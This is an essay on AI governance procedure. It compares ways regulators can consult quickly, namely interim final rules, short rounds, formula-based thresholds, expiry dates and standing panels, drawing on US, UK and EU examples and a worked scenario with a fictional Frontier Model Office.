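Most of this supports quick decisions about particular models, but not making general rules without consultation. Whether developers must report incidents, who pays for testing and how much risk the public should accept are slow-changing questions that governments have known about for years. British ministers have had more than two years to consult on their promised bill, so they cannot reasonably cite the speed of AI to justify consulting less when they introduce it.

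Rules made in a hurry often last. American officials announced in May 2025 that they would not enforce the AI Diffusion rule, but they left it in the regulations until November 2026. More generally, agencies never issued a final version of 69% of interim final rules under President Obama and 82% in Trump's first term, according to an analysis that the Congressional Research Service cites. Many of these rules were probably uncontroversial.

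Hurried rules also tend to contain mistakes. In July 2025 the EPA postponed pollution standards for coke ovens, which make fuel for steelmaking, saying that plants could not comply in time. By the autumn it had decided that they could, and withdrew the postponement. In November Trump exempted all the plants for two years because he thought compliance was impossible. Hart-Curran and Kranz argue that an ordinary consultation might have settled whether the plants could comply, because their engineers and experts working for nearby residents would have had to answer each other.

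Speed also changes who has influence. A government with only a weekend to consult will call the people it already knows. In frontier AI those are three or four large developers, and the White House testing framework reflects their influence.

The speed of AI is also a reason to consult more often. If officials' knowledge goes out of date in six months, they depend more on outsiders to tell them when it has. The difficulty is consulting more often without running a new 12-week consultation every time.

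### Taking comments after the rule

An agency issues an interim final rule before asking for public comments. The steel case shows that this can work adequately as a procedure, because the EPA took comments and published its responses within five months. An AI regulator could use it when a specific danger is too urgent for prior consultation.

The weakness of this method is that people comment on a rule that already exists. Companies have spent money on complying and officials have defended the text in public, so both have reasons to keep it. The agency may never reply to the comments. Companies may have to comply before officials have read them, as with the American rule on remote access to chips. An agency that uses this method should commit to a date for the final rule and should not make anyone take an irreversible step before then.

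### Several short rounds

The EU Code of Practice is the best example of consulting in several short rounds. Each of its three drafts gave participants something more definite to criticise. This approach suits a subject officials are still learning about, because they can correct one draft's errors in the next.

A series of short rounds benefits large organisations most, as the Code also showed, because a charity that has to consult its members cannot keep up. Announcing all the dates months in advance would help a little. It would help more to make one round long, preferably the first, when the main choices are open, and to keep the later ones short and limited to what has changed.

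### Consulting on a method

Officials can sometimes consult once on how they will update a number, then update it without consulting again. American agencies raise their fines in line with inflation every year without taking comments, because Congress fixed the formula in a 2015 law. Applying a formula involves no choice, so the public has nothing to comment on. Gorton accepted the one-year limit on work permits for the same reason.

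Suppose the fictional Frontier Model Office consults on a rule that its licensing threshold will always be one tenth of the largest known training run. If the largest run used 4 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold is 4 × 10²⁵. If a developer then trains a model with 2 × 10²⁷ operations, the threshold rises to 2 × 10²⁶, and staff can publish the new figure the same day.

The formula would keep the number of licensed developers manageable, but it could also exempt a dangerous model from licensing. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations that needed a licence before the threshold rose would no longer need one, though it would be no safer. Consultees should therefore be able to comment on when the formula must lapse, for instance if a model below the threshold causes a serious incident.

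The American FRONTIER Act, a bill that would put a civilian agency in charge of frontier models, is more cautious. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, a new under secretary could raise the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but only through notice and comment. The office describes no power to lower them. If smaller models became dangerous, which is quite likely as training methods improve, the agency would apparently need Congress to lower the thresholds.

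### Expiry dates

If a rule ends automatically, officials must justify it again to keep it. British financial regulation provides a good model. In November 2019 the FCA announced a ban on the mass marketing of speculative mini-bonds, risky loans that companies were selling to ordinary savers. It did not consult first. The law limited the ban to 12 months and did not allow renewal, so the FCA had to consult before making it permanent. It consulted during 2020, and a permanent ban took effect in January 2021.

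The FRONTIER Act would apply the same idea to individual models. The Commerce Secretary could provisionally suspend a model for 45 days after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, then for 90 days on a written finding. Each renewal would need a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Trahan's office says no other federal official could restrict a model on this ground. Anthropic's 18-day suspension in June would have fitted within the first period, and the company would have had written reasons and a hearing.

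But only the developer would have a right to the hearing, so a hospital that thought the Secretary had lifted an order too soon could not demand one. Expiry dates also work badly if officials can renew a rule indefinitely, or if the rule requires equipment that takes longer to install than the rule will last. And a temporary rule has an advantage in the later consultation because people have begun to treat it as normal, and the FCA's temporary ban did become permanent.

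### Standing panels

A regulator can also appoint a group in advance and consult it at short notice. The FCA must maintain panels that represent consumers, large firms and small firms, and it consults them on its policies, sometimes before it publishes a proposal. The members already understand the subject, so they can comment on a draft in days. An AI panel could include people from hospitals, water companies, trade unions and small developers, advised by technical staff and cleared to see confidential tests.

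Governments can ignore an advisory panel, as critics say the Commission did with the AI Act's advisory forum when preparing the Digital Omnibus. They can also rely on a panel too much. Its members get to know the officials, lose touch with the people they represent, and may not be able to tell those people what they have seen. A panel is best used to improve a decision that cannot wait, and its advice should be published as soon as that is safe. It should never be a reason to cancel the public consultation.

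The Frontier Model Office could use several of these methods together. Suppose it learns on a Monday that criminals have found a way to make a released model attack hospital networks, and that Parliament has given it emergency powers. It calls the developer that morning and sends a draft order to its panel. A hospital manager on the panel says that some hospitals use the same model to read scans, so on Tuesday the Office suspends public access but exempts those hospitals. The order lasts 90 days. In the second week the Office publishes its reasons and opens a six-week consultation on a general rule for such attacks, which leaves about five weeks to read the replies before the order ends. To extend the order, the Office must make a new finding that the danger continues, and the speed of AI development is not enough to support that finding.
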